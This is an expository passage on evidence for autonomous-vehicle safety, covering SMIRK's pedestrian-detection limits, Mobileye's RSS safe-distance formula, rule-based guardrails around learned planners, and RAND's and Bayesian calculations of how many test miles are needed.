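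All of the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. The three figures went through the same scenarios, so the worker should be visible in about 29,000 of the images at that range. SMIRK missed him in more than 8% of them, which is over the 7% limit, even though the average for all three figures is 3.2%. Borg and colleagues checked only the child separately against the limit, and the child passed at 0.81%.

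The component also did badly with pedestrians entering or leaving the camera's view, missing them in 226 of 1,031 images (22%). Borg and colleagues had expected trouble with partly hidden people and recorded it in the error log. They still concluded that the component met all its requirements, including the requirement to perform as required in every situation within the operational design domain. That conclusion is hard to accept for these pedestrians unless the limits apply only to averages.

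### Why a score per image is not a score per encounter

A pedestrian in danger appears in many images, and the brake usually needs to recognize her in only one of them. How much the extra images help depends on whether the misses are independent. As an illustration, take a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in single images, and an encounter that lasts one second, or ten images. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing her in all ten is

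0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 × 10⁻¹³

or about 1 in 10 trillion. But suppose instead that the detector always misses people in dark clothing, who make up 5% of pedestrians, and never misses anyone else. Its score per image is still 5%, but now it also misses 5% of pedestrians for the whole encounter. The two detectors would get the same result in a test on separate images, and one of them would be far more dangerous.

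Nearly all of SMIRK's misses came in runs. The detector alone missed the pedestrian in 0.14% of the verification images that contained one within 80 metres. If the misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more. The measured share was 0.13%, roughly 70 times as high. Runs are to be expected because two images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and a frozen network produces similar outputs for similar images.

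The anomaly detector makes this worse by design. Borg and colleagues gave it the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", under which the car ignores an object for good after a single rejection. The rule helps to prevent ghost braking, because a cone has to look unfamiliar only once. But if the detector wrongly rejects a pedestrian in the first image, the car also ignores that pedestrian in the next nine. A 5% chance of a wrong rejection in the first image therefore means a 5% chance that the car ignores the pedestrian throughout the encounter, even if errors in different images are independent.

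Only the fourth requirement in the table applies to successive images, and it covers just half a second. Testing whole encounters requires running the complete system. Borg and colleagues did this in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car, too close for it to stop in time. SMIRK also braked in all 25 repeat runs, in which the researchers varied the numerical settings by up to 10%, and it never braked for a geometric shape.

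These are good results, but 50 runs can miss a rare failure. A brake that failed in one encounter out of 20 would still pass all 50 independent runs about 8% of the time. Only four of the 25 original scenarios involved the construction worker. If SMIRK failed to brake for him in one encounter out of 12, it would still brake in all four about 70% of the time.

### Working down from an acceptable risk

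None of the limits in the table came from a calculation of how many people the brake might fail to save. Engineers can try to calculate a limit by starting with the risk they will accept for the whole vehicle and working down to the component. The following numbers are invented to show the steps.

1. A car maker decides that the brake may fail to respond to a pedestrian in danger at most once in 10 million hours of driving.
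2. Traffic data suggest that a pedestrian is in the car's path, and the driver does not react, once in 10,000 hours. The brake may therefore fail in one such encounter out of 1,000.
3. The maker allots half of these failures to the radar and the brakes, and half to the camera networks. The networks may then miss one pedestrian in 2,000.
4. The engineers convert this into a limit per image, for encounters of ten images.

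The fourth step depends almost entirely on how the misses are related. If they are independent, the networks could miss the pedestrian in 47% of images and still meet the target, because 0.47¹⁰ is about 1 in 2,000. If every miss lasts for the whole encounter, they could miss the pedestrian in only 0.05% of images. SMIRK's limit of 7% lies between these two figures and would be 140 times too lenient in the second case.

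Deriving the limit from the risk also makes the engineers state their assumptions. The calculation uses a rate at which drivers fail to react, and it holds only where the camera works as it did in the tests. If the maker later sells the car in a country where more people walk along unlit roads, the engineers can see which numbers have to change. They could not do this with a 93% limit taken from an example in a guidance document.

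A critic could fairly say that SMIRK's limits were negotiated. The team borrowed most of them from other projects, settled the required box overlap by discussion, and produced two versions of the limit on repeated misses. Even a calculated limit depends on a choice about how much risk to accept. Borg and colleagues cite researchers who argue that accuracy figures cannot establish safety, and that nobody yet knows how to tell when a safety case has addressed a concern well enough.

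Borg and colleagues did check some of the borrowed numbers. They compared the 4-second trigger with the braking distances at different speeds, and they tested whether the 93% was workable, first in a feasibility study and then in the system tests. Publishing a limit, even a negotiated one, also lets others hold the developers to it. Outsiders could notice the change from 1% to 3% only because the team had published its requirements.

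This defence is convincing for the 4 seconds, because the car's braking distance doesn't depend on the team's preferences. It is weaker for the 93%. A feasibility study shows that a network can reach a limit, and 25 successful scenarios show that the system can work at that level, but neither shows that the remaining misses are acceptable.

The simulator limits the evidence further. Apart from moving clouds, the scenery barely changes, and every pedestrian has the same radar signature. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that very similar tests could give considerably different results in two simulators. The researchers think SMIRK's requirements would carry over to a real car, but that the data and deployment stages would change the most. The safety case covers only the learned component, and RISE assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262.

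A company would have to fill these gaps before using such a component in a production car. Borg and colleagues expected companies to need a solid safety argument to show compliance with a standard on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which ISO was still preparing when they wrote. ISO published the document in 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800.

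## Mobileye's formula for a safe distance

SMIRK's developers limited how often a network may misread an image. A self-driving car must also decide how to respond to what it detects. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, sets a performance threshold for perception but tries to prove that the car's decisions are safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the company's rules for those decisions, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

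Mobileye justifies the split by pointing out that perception has right answers. There either is a car ahead or there isn't, so engineers can count the errors. But people may disagree about whether to yield at a junction, and the most cautious choice isn't always the best one. On a street lined with parked cars, for example, the safest speed is so slow that it would block traffic. The company therefore wants regulators to define which risks are reasonable.

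RSS does not promise that a car will never be in a crash. A car with traffic on all sides cannot stop the others from hitting it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that the only way to rule this out is to stay in the parking lot. Their aim is a car that never *causes* a crash. They started from the legal duty to take reasonable care and reduced it to five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
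- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way when another driver fails to give it.
- Be careful where the view is blocked.
- Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

The formula for a safe distance makes the rule about hitting someone from behind precise.

### Comparing two stopping distances

Two cars drive one behind the other in the same lane. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as RSS assumes any car will. The rear car takes some time to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating during that time. Then it brakes, but only gently. The formula uses these quantities:

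- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- t, the rear car's response time
- a, the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time
- b_min, the braking that the rear car will at least apply
- b_max, the hardest braking that the front car will apply

The front car travels v_f² / (2·b_max) before it stops. The rear car travels v_r·t + ½·a·t² during its response time, by the end of which its speed is v_r + a·t. It then needs another (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_min) to stop. The gap has to cover the difference:

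d_min = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Comparing where the cars stop is enough to tell whether they collide. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's 8 m/s². The front car stops after 400/16 = 25 metres. The rear car covers 21 metres while responding, reaches 22 m/s and needs another 484/8 = 60.5 metres, which makes 81.5 in all. The minimum distance is

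81.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

The two-second rule that many drivers learn, which Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* compares with the formula, gives only 40 metres at this speed.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the car must start braking at b_min or harder within its response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A planner chooses the car's manoeuvres, and RSS only limits what the planner may then command. In the 2017 design, the planner chose every tenth of a second from about 10,000 options, such as staying two seconds behind a particular car, and engineers could use machine learning to help score the options. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* claims that RSS's limits work with any method of choosing manoeuvres.

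### What the proof guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying the rule never hits the car in front. A stopped car may set off only if the gap is safe, and no collision can happen while the gap stays safe. The gap can become unsafe only by shrinking past the minimum distance. The formula defines that minimum so that a car that then brakes as required either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision. If it stops, it must wait for a safe gap before moving again. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe.

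When several cars are nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest. The limits never conflict, because the rule never requires a car to speed up. If the rule also required a car to accelerate away from a vehicle approaching fast from behind, the car might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

The researchers used 26 definitions to extend the rules to lane changes, junctions, car parks, pedestrians and hidden objects. They proved that no collisions would occur if every road user followed the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for following distance using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. The paper also converted its model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

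The guarantee holds only if the car measures the gap and both speeds correctly and its brakes and tyres achieve b_min, which they may not do on ice. The front car must also not reverse or brake harder than b_max. If the front car in the example hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the car behind needs a gap of nearly 81.5 metres but has only 56.5.

The claim that an RSS car never causes an accident also depends on what counts as causing one. Under RSS, road users are responsible for a collision only if they broke the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing against a red light when a car is already too close to stop. The car must avoid her if it can do so without causing another crash, but if it can't and hits her, it is not responsible. In another example, a car swerves around a stopped vehicle at the last moment, and the car behind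 hits the stopped vehicle. Neither vehicle in the collision has broken a rule. The rear car could have prevented the crash by always leaving enough room to stop for a hidden obstacle. That would take about 45 metres at 30 m/s even with very strong brakes, and drivers on highways often leave much less.

These allocations of blame are defensible, and human drivers get the same allowance. But because of them, a fleet could follow RSS perfectly and still have a high death rate, so a regulator who judges cars by their crash rates would need evidence besides compliance with RSS.

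### A threshold inside the formula

Someone also has to choose the values used in the formula. The table changes only the hardest braking assumed for the car in front and keeps the example's other values. The last column gives the traffic one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Assumed hardest braking by the front car | Minimum distance | Cars per hour |
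|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 31.5 m | 1,970 |
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,350 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 1,080 |
| unlimited (the front car might stop instantly) | 81.5 m | 830 |

Lowering the front car's assumed maximum braking from 8 to 6 m/s² lets about 16% more cars through. But if a front car brakes at 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies. A rear car that had kept 48.2 metres and braked at only 4 m/s² would hit it at about 29 km/h. The rear car could avoid the crash by braking at 4.7 m/s², so a front car that brakes harder than assumed will often do no harm, but nothing guarantees this.

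Traffic data can show how often drivers brake harder than 6 m/s², but deciding what frequency is acceptable requires judgement, as with the miss rate for a pedestrian detector. The formula therefore contains a performance threshold, even though engineers can prove that the software applies the formula correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and want regulators to set the values. They would allow different values for wet or icy roads, and for computers, which respond faster than people. Cutting the response time in the example to half a second reduces the minimum distance to 40.4 metres.

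IEEE, the international engineering association, standardised part of this approach in April 2022 as IEEE 2846. For a set of traffic scenarios, the standard lists the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users that a developer's safety model must consider. It is meant to be technology-neutral, so a developer can use RSS or another model. In 2024 IEEE added a guide, IEEE 3321, on finding and justifying values for the assumptions about that behaviour, and it has since approved an amendment to the original standard. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. United Nations rules go further in one situation by including a formula for responding to cars that cut in.

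### One perception failure in a billion hours

The formula can't keep a car at a safe distance from a vehicle it hasn't detected, so Mobileye needs a separate target for perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at one per million hours of driving. They assumed society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, so they allowed one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours. Checking that directly would take more than a billion hours of recorded driving, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars.

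Their alternative is to build three sensing subsystems with different technologies, test each one separately, and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. The car then misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability p in an hour. If the errors are independent, any given pair fails together with probability p². There are three pairs, so the chance of a miss is at most 3p². The chance of braking for a danger that doesn't exist is also at most 3p². To allow for errors that are not quite independent, the researchers multiply by a factor c:

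probability of a dangerous error per hour ≤ 6·c·p²

If c is 1, the target of one in a billion requires a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one error of each kind in 77,000 hours. The researchers propose collecting on the order of 100,000 hours of test data for each subsystem, which a company can realistically do.

The result then depends on c. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it should be small because the sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but metal objects can confuse it, while cameras have trouble with bad weather but not with metal objects. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there.

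This is plausible, but the proposed tests could not confirm it. If c were 100, subsystems that each met their own target would together make dangerous errors once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. A 100,000-hour test would have only about a 1% chance of including one. SMIRK's misses came in runs within a single camera channel, and a company would need much more data to measure how often failures in different channels coincide.

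Mobileye later settled on two channels, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes them as two completely separate self-driving systems. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calculates how often such a pair would fail together. If each channel goes 10,000 hours between failures (nearly 14 years of driving two hours a day) and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, which beats the goal of once in 10 million. But if just 1% of one channel's failures coincide with a failure of the other, both fail once in a million hours, ten times as often as the goal allows.

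Many perception errors don't cause a crash because nothing is in the way when they occur. Researchers including three from Mobileye used this fact in *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) to work back from an acceptable collision rate to an acceptable rate of perception errors, as engineers could have done for SMIRK. Using data from German highways, they calculated that the perception error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ for a car to drive a million hours between collisions. The rates of errors and critical situations both vary with speed, traffic and type of road, so a limit derived on those highways would not apply in a city.

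Mobileye has since changed how it states its overall goal. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, a standard called positive risk balance. This is a much lower bar than a thousandfold improvement. Under this framework, that isn't sufficient, because the human average includes drunk and careless drivers. A company must also eliminate unreasonable risk and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

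### The dispute over end-to-end networks

Like the simple braking rule, RSS suits a modular system. In 2023, Tesla indicated that it would replace most of its hand-written driving code with a single network. Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, and Shashua, its chief executive, responded in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023). They argued that such a network is neither sufficient nor necessary for self-driving, and made three objections.

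One is that a car's speed past a row of parked cars affects everyone on the street, so they think the public should have a say in it through regulation. Regulators can set b_max in a formula, but they have no obvious way to dictate exactly how a network will behave in every situation.

They also argued that engineers must be able to correct a mistake without making the car drive worse in other situations. Retraining a network on new examples can damage skills it already had, and they cited evidence that the language model GPT-4 had become worse as its developers tried to improve it.

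Their remaining objection was to the performance of Tesla's software. They wrote that it had gone roughly an hour between failures in a recent live demonstration, and that each tenfold improvement is harder than the one before.

This last objection is the weakest. It rests on one drive and on the mistakes language models made in 2023, and both driving systems and language models have changed a great deal since. Mobileye also sells a competing product. The points about public control and about repairing mistakes are more lasting, because they would apply even to a network that drove very well.

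Defenders of end-to-end networks reply that hand-written rules cannot cover every traffic situation. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that networks trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to construction zones and emergency vehicles, although nobody programmed those responses.

That is a strong argument against writing the whole planner by hand, but a weaker one against RSS, because a rule about following distance works the same way whether the vehicle ahead is a taxi or a carnival float. Rare situations still cause trouble for RSS when they change who has priority. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the car has to interpret the gesture before it can apply the right rule.

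Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye call neural networks crucial, provided that engineers embed them in a larger system that also contains ordinary code. But an end-to-end network may not represent the gap between cars anywhere, so a developer who wants to check its plans against a formula needs another way to measure that gap.

### Rule-based checks around learned planners

NVIDIA, which makes chips and driving software, uses this arrangement in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, pairing an end-to-end driving system with a "parallel classical safety stack". In a diagram from the company's brief for Halos, its safety system, sensor data go both to the end-to-end network and to a modular system with separate perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails sit between these two systems and the controls, and the car follows either what NVIDIA labels a validated plan, which comes from the network,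 or what it labels a fallback plan. According to SelfDrivingCars360, a website about the industry, the guardrails are deterministic, rule-based functions and include automatic emergency braking.

When NVIDIA launched Halos, Marco Pavone, a lead researcher on autonomous vehicles at the company, gave the reason for such a design. He said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", so engineers cannot check them part by part and then combine the results. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a similar design for robotaxis, which pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz have joint plans for 2026 for supervised systems, in which the driver is a further safeguard.

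Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, calls its approach "Verifiable AI". It treats the clear parts of the traffic code as *invariants*, rules that the truck must always obey. The company accepts that the code leaves some questions open, such as how quickly to slow down after another driver cuts in. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a "Proposer-Ranker" design, in which one part of the software proposes many possible behaviours and another ranks them. Engineers can also inspect intermediate results to try to find out, for example, whether a truck that ran a red light failed to detect the light, misread its colour, mispredicted what other drivers would do or made a bad decision. The company doubts that any system sold as end-to-end will be so in practice, because its makers will need some way to keep it within the rules.

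These are the companies' own descriptions, and there is little independent evidence of how well the combinations work. An outside firm, Edge Case, audited Aurora's safety case against industry standards, according to a company press release carried by the radio station KBEW 98 Country. That audit reviewed Aurora's argument and evidence rather than testing the trucks with and without the checks. The CLA won a top award from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, but Euro NCAP's ratings combine crash protection with active safety features, so they don't isolate the effect of the second stack either.

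Researchers have made more direct comparisons in simulation, though mostly of their own designs. *SafetyNet* (2021) put a rule-based fallback layer around a learned planner. The layer replaced the planner's path if, for example, it left the drivable surface or ran into the predicted path of another road user. Collisions fell by 95% and close calls by 40%, but overly passive driving, which holds up traffic, rose by 29.5%.

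*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several ways of supervising a driving system, including one based on RSS. The RSS version could not keep the car going in either of the two tests where an object stayed in front of it, and its interventions required braking at 8 m/s². The researchers were promoting a rival design that switches between channels, and different RSS parameters might have done better. Still, braking that hard on a busy road endangers the car behind, especially if its driver has left only the usual gap.

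Switching between systems adds risks. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of research on fallback systems, warns that the logic for voting or handing over control can itself fail, and that researchers have paid too little attention to this. In a design like NVIDIA's, guardrails that reject a good plan could make the car brake unnecessarily, and guardrails that accept a bad one would leave the fallback plan unused.

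## RAND's calculation of how many miles would prove safety

Formulas and guardrails restrict what a car may do, but they don't show how often the whole car will kill someone. The obvious way to find out is to drive it and count the deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American policy institute, calculated how much driving this would take. It concluded that a company would need hundreds of millions of miles, and for some questions hundreds of billions, far more than it could drive before putting a car on sale.

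### From a death rate to 275 million miles

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million. Suppose an automated car has exactly this death rate, λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of driving n miles without one is

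P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

After 92 million miles this probability is still 37%. A clean record of that length is weak evidence, because a car no safer than a human driver would often achieve it by luck. For 95% confidence, the chance of such luck must fall to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock used a binomial formula, which treats every mile as a separate trial, and got the same figure. The 95% confidence level means that a car with a higher death rate than human drivers would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe enough. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence when it tests components, and using that level here would cut the distance to 64 million miles.

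Many cars that are safer than human drivers would also fail this test. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. After one death, the company can continue the test, but it needs a total of 435 million miles without a second death to reach the same confidence.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rates takes fewer miles. The table shows RAND's results, with human drivers' rate per 100 million miles at the top of each column.

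| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from how much a count of deaths varies by chance, which is about √x for a count of x. An estimate is therefore accurate to within 20% when 1.96/√x = 0.2, which gives 96 deaths. At the human death rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.

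For the third row, Kalra and Paddock assumed that the automated cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 124 deaths and the automated cars in about 99, and a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the cars were only 5% safer, the study would need 215 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the smallest distance in the deaths column and about 500 years to cover the largest.

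Crash rates are a poor substitute for death rates, even though the mileage needed to measure them looks manageable. Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles up to 2015, none of them fatal. An outside comparison suggested that the cars might have fewer property-damage-only crashes than human drivers, but it couldn't support any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

### The same problem in aircraft software

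Aviation engineers had faced this problem decades earlier. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of an aircraft type, and engineers translate this into a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the same formula, showing this through testing would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years of continuous flying by 100 aircraft.

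In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that no feasible test could establish such low rates, even for conventional software. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) write in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that engineers could not convincingly show that the software was free of faults, nor could they feasibly test it enough to show that the remaining faults would rarely cause a disaster. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an online discussion among safety engineers, Strigini (2025) recalls that flying before certification added almost nothing to the confidence people already had.

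Western aviation authorities responded by accepting evidence of good development practice instead of statistics on design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator also asks for independent checks that include statistical testing, though usually for systems with less extreme targets. The aviation approach would be hard to apply to a driving network because machine learning undermines the established ways of verifying software.

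Safety is easier to demonstrate through testing for cars than for aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 3 in 10 million hours, some 270 times the aviation limit, and car makers can build much larger fleets. In the same online discussion, Derek Jones called RAND's 400-year estimate for the 8.8 billion miles "silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months.

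Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked whether a company could prove a car safe before mass use, and that a fleet of 100,000 cars is already mass use. Jones is right that a large fleet can supply the evidence, but collecting it that way exposes the public to the risk that the evidence should have ruled out beforehand.

### Different roads and new releases

The formula works even if some miles are more dangerous than others, as long as the test contains the same mix of miles as later use. For example, a car might cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on dry roads and 4 in the rain. If a fifth of its miles are in the rain, the average is 1.2, slightly worse than human drivers. On that mix of roads, the car would have less than a 4% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Testing only on dry roads would raise the chance to 25%.

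The human death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. The rate includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall figure. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known exactly, and they note that allowing for uncertainty would raise the required mileage further. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that companies have an incentive to pick a baseline that makes their cars look safer, for example by comparing automated cars in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk conditions.

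Software updates cause a harder problem. If an engineer changes the assumed deceleration in the simple braking rule, a reviewer can work out which situations the change affects. But retraining a network to fix a mistake changes weights that the network also uses in unrelated situations.

A toy detector with two weights shows how retraining can fix one error and cause another. It reports a pedestrian when 0.8·u + 0.5·m is greater than 1, where u measures how upright a shape is and m how much it moves. It misses a person standing still, with u = 1 and m = 0. Retraining on that example might raise the first weight from 0.8 to 1.1, which fixes the miss. But a signpost with u = 0.95 and m = 0, which used to score 0.76, now scores 1.045, and the car brakes for it. In a network with millions of weights, engineers cannot list every situation that retraining will affect.

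A cautious company could therefore restart its count of miles with each release. If it released new software every six weeks, it would need about 11,000 cars driving day and night to reach 275 million miles before the next release. With weekly updates, it would need about 65,000. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) notes that the usual statistical methods require this restart after any change to the system or to where people use it.

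Restarting the mile count after a software change seems wasteful when the change is small. But if the company adds all its miles together, it takes credit for the record of software it no longer uses.

### Adding miles to an earlier belief

Engineers also know something about a car before it reaches public roads. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a probability and update it as the miles accumulate. But the usual method requires a complete probability distribution for the death rate, and nobody can justify every detail of one. When few or no deaths occur during a test, those details can determine the result.

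In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The engineers state only a belief they can defend. The researchers then consider every distribution that fits this belief and report the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

In one example, the engineers are 90% sure before road testing that the car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. In the worst case that fits this belief, there is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times as safe and a 10% chance that it is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1. Over 69 million miles, the safe car has a 99% chance of causing no deaths, and the dangerous one has a 47% chance. If no deaths occur, the odds become

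9 × 0.99 / 0.47 ≈ 19

Odds of 19 to 1 are a probability of 95%, so after a quarter of RAND's mileage the engineers are 95% sure that the car is safe enough. RAND's 95%, however, was not the probability that the car is safe enough. Engineers who start out only 10% sure need 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

The saving depends on a very strong initial belief, and without good grounds for the 90%, the 69 million miles prove very little. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from simple safety monitors, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Bishop and colleagues are more doubtful about monitors, because dangerous situations can be hard to detect and nobody can estimate how well a monitor works independently of the car it protects.

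Under this method, a single death also raises the requirement sharply, from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion in the example, by the formula of Zhao and colleagues. The engineers' belief leaves open the possibility that the car is almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would practically never kill anyone, so in this worst case a death is far more likely to mean that the car is dangerous.

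The same approach gives a new release partial credit for the miles an earlier release drove. Suppose the old release has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company wants 95% confidence that the new one is at least as safe as human drivers. If the engineers are certain that the new release is no worse than the old, the new release needs no miles of its own. If they are 99% sure, it needs 19 million miles without a death, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million.

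The last figure exceeds even what the old release needed when it had no record, because the calculation for the old release assumed 90% confidence that it was safe, while the one for the new release assumes only 80% confidence that it is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues still advise against discarding the old evidence.

In their calculation, beyond a certain point, more safe driving by the old release *lowers* confidence in the new one, because a nearly perfect predecessor is harder to match. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues remove this effect for changes where the new release is probably no worse however safe the old one was, such as adding an independent monitor that can only prevent failures. The old record then always helps, but only up to a limit. If engineers are 90% sure that the change did no harm, even an endless clean record for the old release cannot raise their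 confidence in the new one above about 90% before it starts driving.

Retraining a network fits this condition badly, because it can cause failures in situations that the old release handled well. A company could check how often its past retrainings made the driving worse, but it would have to judge by frequent events such as hard braking, since no release drives far enough for anyone to compare death rates.

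Using frequent events requires detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the log shows only that a failure occurred, even a cautious analyst may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, even a detailed log may not show whether the car would otherwise have crashed, so someone has to reconstruct that.

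### Releasing a few cars at a time

Mileage statistics should inform the decision to release a car, but they become available only afterward. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, therefore want companies to test cars before release in scenarios that systematically cover the operational design domain. This can reveal weaknesses cheaply. But quantities such as speed and distance vary continuously, so testers have to divide them into steps, and the car may fail at a value between two they tested.

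Bishop and colleagues propose releasing cars in stages. At each stage, the company estimates the chance that its current fleet will have no accident before the next review, which is easier than proving a death rate for all future driving. Their simplest case is a vehicle for a restricted place such as a mine, where engineers may be 90% sure that the software has no dangerous faults. After any period without accidents, they can be at least 94% sure that the vehicle will complete another five times as much driving without one.

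For cars on public roads, the researchers start from a weaker belief and a small pilot. In their example, the decision maker is 80% sure that the accident rate is no more than one in 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of no accidents. Any amount of safe driving justifies three times as much further driving. One car drives for a month, three cars the next month, and nine the month after. These 13 car-months justify another 39, or a little over four months for nine cars.

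The approach has limits for a growing company, because a fleet that gains cars at a constant rate uses up the permitted driving faster. A record that would justify five more years of driving for a fixed fleet justifies only about a year and a half for a fleet that has grown steadily for one year. A software update also raises the earlier question of how much of the record still counts. But unlike a single large launch, staged release limits the harm if the initial belief was wrong.

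### Early release or a higher bar

Most of these calculations use the average human driver as the bar, but a regulator could set it higher. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model covers 500 scenarios of how the cars arrive, spread and improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

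Early release saved more lives over 30 years in every scenario RAND explored, and over 15 years in nearly all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the long-term difference could reach hundreds of thousands of deaths.

A 10% improvement alone cannot produce so large a number. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in a year. If automated cars took over all driving at once and stayed 10% safer, they would prevent about 3,500 deaths a year, or 106,000 in 30 years. The rest has to come from later improvement, and Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster when they are on the road sooner. That is plausible for software that learns from fleet data, but companies can also learn from supervised tests and simulation. The size of the benefit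 therefore depends heavily on this assumption, though replacing human drivers with safer cars would save lives even if the cars never improved.

It is hard to confirm that the cars are 10% safer, because showing a 10% improvement in the death rate takes about 51 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A regulator who adopts the lower 10% standard must therefore rely on other evidence, and if that evidence is wrong, releasing the cars early could cause deaths.

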